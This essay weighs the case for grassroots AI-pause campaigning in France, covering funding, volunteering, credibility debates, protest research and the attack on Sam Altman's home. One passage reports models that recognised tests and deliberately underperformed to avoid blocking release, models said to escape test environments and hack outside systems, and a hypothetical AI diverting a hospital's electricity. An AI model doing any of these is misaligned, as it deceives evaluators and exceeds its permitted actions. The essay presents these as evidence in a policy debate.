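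In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) says that grassroots campaigning is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety given its urgency, and that groups need more money within weeks. Gates founded Humans in Control, a grassroots group, so this is an insider's judgement, though one based on full-time experience of the work. Similarly, *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* says that PauseAI was, until recently, the only major AI safety organisation its writer knew of that did any activism or coalition-building.

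In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against building a popular movement because people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and feel betrayed when the demands change. AI safety may have to change its demands often as the technology and politics change, and its policies and ideas don't hold a wide audience's interest well. If he is right, more money would make the problem worse, since a larger movement is harder to redirect.

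Da Rui and Fournes think a fixed demand is an advantage because a movement with a precise goal is harder for others to take over. But a fixed demand would also make it hard for them to keep their promise to back something better than a pause, since a federation with "pause" in its name can't easily tell thousands of supporters that it now prefers something else.

No large funder seems to have published its reasons for turning PauseAI down, but some individual donors have explained theirs. Besides the one who was put off by PauseAI's absence from the United States and China, another refused to give because PauseAI shares a name and had early links with PauseAI US. Neither said that organising voters is useless. The CeSIA commenter thought funding PauseAI was "probably" among the best uses of money in AI safety, but wanted more time to think about it and isn't a grantmaker. The Future of Life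 Institute evidently judged the work worth funding.

Advocacy may also be neglected because donors who made their money from AI companies don't want to fund a campaign to stop those companies from building better models. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could therefore bring a lot of new money to research and very little to Pause IA, which would leave advocacy neglected for reasons unrelated to its value.

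On balance, the low funding is a reason to consider this work seriously, but only a weak reason to choose it. What PauseAI did with extra money is better evidence. When it announced the Future of Life Institute grant in 2025, it had chapters in 13 countries. A year later it had more than 15 national groups, a coordinated campaign across 12 of them and its largest march so far. This growth is real but falls well short of proving that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, as Fournes claims with at least 80 percent confidence.

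The field is also less neglected than it was. In August, Humans in Control (HIC) appointed Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, as its executive director. HIC's work is mostly American, so it only slightly weakens the argument for organising in France. The CeSIA commenter says CeSIA no longer does this kind of movement-building there.

### Who the work suits, and how to try it

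Advocacy makes most sense for people who are good with groups and would give up little by doing it. A maths teacher who was a founding director of PauseAI Australia wrote that he had no technical skills or capital, and that writing to politicians was probably the most useful thing he could do. An engineer with ten years' experience gives up much more, in salary and in research that few others could do. Fournes's choice is easier to defend because his background was useful on television and in podcasts, where an engineer who worries about AI is more persuasive than a professional campaigner. France needs only a few such spokespeople, and many other jobs in a campaign group don't need an engineer.

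PauseAI seems to need organisers more than it needs other volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes report about two hundred applications to volunteer each month and say that, across the federation, people are arriving faster than it can take them in. Someone who can train ten beginners is therefore much more useful to it than another beginner. Experience in a trade union, a student association or a political campaign is probably better preparation than a course on AI.

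Strong belief in the cause is a poor guide to whether someone suits advocacy work. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends in the campaign and experience of organising. Someone who is convinced about AI risk but dreads meetings will probably not last in this work.

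The easiest way to test whether this work suits someone is to go to a few meetings of a local Pause IA group, write to a deputy and ask for an appointment. Organising one public talk is a harder test and closer to the real job, because it involves finding a room, persuading strangers to come and getting some of them to help next time. Research and policy are worth trying too, for instance by reproducing a small published experiment, or by writing a two-page brief on a bill and asking someone who works in parliament to criticise it. All of this fits into evenings and weekends.

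Many employees in France can try this work without resigning. The law lets them take six to eleven months of unpaid sabbatical leave and then return to their job or a similar one, whereas people who resign usually lose their right to unemployment benefit. The six-month minimum is about as long as Fournes took to decide.

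## Does the campaigning help or harm the credibility of AI safety in France?

Much of the French criticism relevant to Pause IA is aimed at others, mainly the American companies and writers who talk about AI catastrophe. It still affects the association, because people who have already heard the argument from a Silicon Valley executive may not reconsider it when a French volunteer makes it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

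Rémi Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* ("an AI pause between what and what?"), lists the problems that sceptics think talk of an apocalypse hides: a financial bubble, the deskilling of work, the concentration of wealth, the footprint of data centres and the arms industry's use of AI. Noyon, who writes the newsletter 420ppm, usually sides with these sceptics. His examples of alarmism are American, such as the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

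But Noyon also doubts his own side. He compares it to the geologists who were slow to accept that humans could change the climate, partly because their training taught them to think in long cycles. He suspects that his amusement at developers who say they are building "god in a box" could be the same kind of mistake. His doubt is a good reason to hear the argument out, though it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

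The Hiatus coalition objects to AI on other grounds. Its signatories include leading figures from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, Attac France, the Solidaires trade union and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. In its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, Hiatus blames AI for exploiting workers, worsening discrimination and speeding up ecological damage, and it demands democratic control and drastic limits on use. The manifesto doesn't mention extinction or Pause IA. It also dismisses the EU's AI Act as a way of promoting the market, whereas Maxime Fournes told Gresea that he supports the Act as a first step.

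Le Mouton numérique, a collective whose president signed the manifesto, comes closer to making the distraction charge. It told Gresea that fighting the scoring algorithm of the CAF, the French family benefits agency, made the dangers of AI far more tangible than the remote dystopias of science fiction did. But it admitted that its own campaign had a similar problem, because the press wrote about the algorithm and neglected the people whose benefits the agency had frozen. Those people would have been no better off if human officials had picked them for inspection.

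Fournes replies that too few people know about any of the risks, and that those who learn about one kind usually learn about the other. He adds that regulators who look only at today's harms will always be late, since they need about six months to analyse a problem and another year or two to regulate it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the distraction claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

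This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, at least for British and American readers. But an individual can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can investigate both. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether talk of extinction takes up parliamentary time or research money, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the debate.

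In the French parliament, existential risks may even be the neglected ones. In April 2026, Opecst, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, held a hearing on where AI was going. According to the record, *Où va l'IA* (2026), Senator Corinne Narassiguin said that existential risks remained very present but attention had moved to shorter-term ones. This is one senator's impression, but she had helped write the office's report on AI.

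A more practical worry for Pause IA is that extinction may be a poor message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report more concern when the harm is part of everyday life, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. This finding supports Pause IA's decision to campaign on jobs.

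### Is the alarm a form of advertising?

The feminist newspaper Parti des femmes makes the accusation of hype against AI companies in *IA : prêcher l'apocalypse, chercher le profit* (2026). It says it is hard to tell whether AI executives believe their own warnings or use them to hide a race for profit. It also calls for international regulation, a position close to Pause IA's.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Noyon quotes the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, as saying that claims of imminent human-level AI keep investment flowing. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more afraid. On that account, reducing the fear would have little effect on investment.

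Events in 2026 made the question harder. In June, Anthropic argued for a system that would let companies slow down together. By September its head, Dario Amodei, was calling for a coordinated strategy to regulate the pace of frontier development. Parti des femmes reports that other industry leaders also said they shared the fears of Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Noyon notes that one could read all this as nervousness before the companies' stock market listings.

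A company that only wanted to excite investors would have little reason to suggest limits on its next product, although the timing fits the charge of hype. A better cynical explanation is that a slowdown for everyone protects whoever is ahead. An offer to slow down if every rival does the same commits a company to very little until the rivals agree. We could learn more from what the companies do when slowing down would hurt their business, for example whether they support a specific law that would delay their own models.

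The companies' statements make it harder to dismiss a pause as a fringe idea, but they don't prove the campaigners right. That would take evidence about the technology, not endorsements from the people selling it. The statements are also awkward for Pause IA, because a French audience that distrusts big technology companies now hears a similar message from them and from Pause IA.

Hugues Bersini, a Brussels computer scientist who shares the alarm about losing control of AI, told Gresea that AI companies exploit famous scientists' warnings. This seems to me an accurate description of how sincere warnings and self-interested publicity can coexist.

 

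Fournes prefers to rely on independent researchers, many of whom could earn millions at commercial labs but choose to work for modest salaries at nonprofits. Their choice is good evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are correct.

### Do the claims outrun the science?

In its last major report on AI, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), Opecst called AI that surpasses human abilities an "uncertain hypothesis". It considered the scientific basis for this hypothesis fragile, including the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. It cited Yann LeCun, the French Turing Award winner, who thought current AI lacked common sense and real autonomy. LeCun had also told Opecst to expect much smaller advances in the following years.

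That forecast now looks wrong. At the Opecst hearing in April 2026, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that in a year AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. In September, Parti des femmes reported OpenAI's claim that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, entirely on their own. Critics accused the company of stealing a mathematician's data and understating how much people had helped.

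Some French researchers still deny that these systems reason. Laurent Simon, a computer science professor, told the hearing that a model's "reasoning" is more like a novel in which a character talks through his thoughts. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne Université, called the reasoning a sort of illusion. This matters less for safety than it might seem, because a system that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not it reasons. Chatila himself asked whether human control would always be possible.

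However, fast progress doesn't show that people will lose control, and Noyon's criticism is most useful on this point. He thinks campaigners constantly slide from one claim to another. They give examples of people using AI in human power struggles to make existing threats worse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but conclude that a sentient superintelligence will rise above those struggles and take over.

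Noyon is right that evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, but some cases fall between the two. Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA told the hearing about experiments in which models recognised a test and deliberately did badly, because a high score might have stopped their developers from releasing them. Parti des femmes mentions models that escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. It blames careless companies, arguing that a machine only does what people program it to do. The companies may have been careless, but developers train these models rather than programming each behaviour, so the models could hack those systems without anyone telling them to.

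The takeover argument doesn't depend on sentience either. Bersini gives the example of an AI that diverts a hospital's electricity to help complete its task. That is still far from an existential catastrophe. Campaigners would be more convincing if they said which steps in the argument researchers have observed and which they infer. Fournes's claim of unanimity is unlikely to persuade members of parliament who have heard from both LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

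### Does protest make the field look extreme?

Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs Opecst, told the hearing that nobody could stop AI and that it would be unrealistic to try to go further than safeguards. He said some people may choose to keep travelling by carriage. He was replying to a Green senator's doubts about AI, not to Pause IA, but his remark shows how easily a politician can hear a demand to stop as hostility to progress.

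Peaceful policy organisations face this problem too. Senator Piednoir recalled a video about an AI-run paperclip factory that had made a strong impression on the office in 2024. Grimonpont pointed out that CeSIA had co-produced it. Chatila objected that it showed a stupid AI, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. He still remembered the video more than a year later, but it hadn't persuaded him.

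There is little sign that campaigning has reduced CeSIA's access to institutions. Pause IA had been active for more than two years when Opecst invited Grimonpont, who asked for a binding international agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ban the most dangerous uses and capabilities. CeSIA also teaches at leading French institutions and assesses manipulation risks for the European Commission. We can't tell whether it would have received more invitations without the campaigning, but the CeSIA commenter on PauseAI's funding appeal was broadly favourable.

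Social scientists call the effect of a movement's more radical groups on support for its moderate ones the radical flank effect. A radical group can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it can put people off the whole cause. The experiments were on other movements, and their results conflict.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on the climate. Radical tactics by one faction increased support for the moderate faction, but a radical agenda did not. Pause IA combines an ambitious demand with conventional tactics, so these results count against the hope that it will make CeSIA look moderate.

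The most relevant French evidence is about climate protest. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants learned about one of four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. The extreme protests also did not help a more moderate group.

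Smaller studies suggest that disruptive protests may damage only the activists' own reputation. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint lowered participants' opinion of the protesters but did not measurably lower their opinion of the wider climate movement.

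These results suggest that Pause IA's tactics carry little risk, since its marches resemble the mildest protest in the French experiment. Its language may be riskier. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property, and some listeners will consider warnings of human extinction inflammatory.

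### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fortune reported that he had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one he wrote that midnight was close and it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. It found no explicit call to violence in his messages.

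Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Fortune that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and said that ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment.

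Thirty-four messages in two years is a weak connection, and it was with the international server rather than the French association. But some of the suspicion also falls on Pause IA because it shares the name.

The federation has safeguards besides its ban on violence. Local groups refer press requests to their national team, which passes the important ones to the federation's communications director. PauseAI refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster violence and promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Fournes also argues that destroying a data centre would achieve nothing, because copies of the models exist all over the world.

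These rules govern members and partners, but not a stranger who reads a public server and concludes that everyone he loves is about to die. A ban on violence therefore only partly answers Weiss-Blatt's criticism. Campaigners who believe the danger is real can't reasonably keep quiet about it, but they can avoid presenting extinction as certain and can give frightened people something peaceful to do.

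Choosing partners is also hard, because their connections can reflect on Pause IA. In November 2025, callers told police that a founder of Stop AI, a separate American group, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and is committed to non-violence. In March 2026, Stop AI joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race", which is also the name of Pause IA's partner in the Paris march. This doesn't implicate Pause IA in anything, but a hostile journalist could easily link it to Stop AI.

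Caution could also limit Pause IA's audience. PauseAI avoids associating itself with general anti-AI feeling so that people don't mistake it for a Luddite movement. In France, that feeling is strong in some of the unions and rights groups behind Hiatus, which have far more members than Pause IA and could help it reach many more people.

### How campaigning could help

Campaigners think many people worry about AI but keep quiet because they assume others would find them odd. If enough people speak up, others may feel safe joining them. A march can help even if it changes no one's mind, because it shows people who were already worried that they aren't alone.

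Campaigning may also bring in views that official discussions leave out. At the end of the Opecst hearing, the philosopher Daniel Andler observed that all the participants were interested in AI and supported its development, and so were inclined to convince themselves that progress was inevitable. Pause IA was not among the witnesses. A group that questions whether companies should build superintelligence at all could correct some of that bias, if it gets its facts right.

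It is less clear whether the campaigning makes moderate proposals easier to accept. CeSIA's proposed ban on certain capabilities is milder than a halt to all frontier development, and a politician who has heard both might see the ban as a compromise. But just after hearing CeSIA's proposal, Piednoir said that going beyond safeguards was illusory.

A survey experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could show one group of French people a report on a Pause IA march and another group an unrelated article, then ask both groups what they think of CeSIA's proposal and whether they would trust an AI safety researcher. A sample as large as the French climate study's should be enough to detect even a small gain or loss in credibility.
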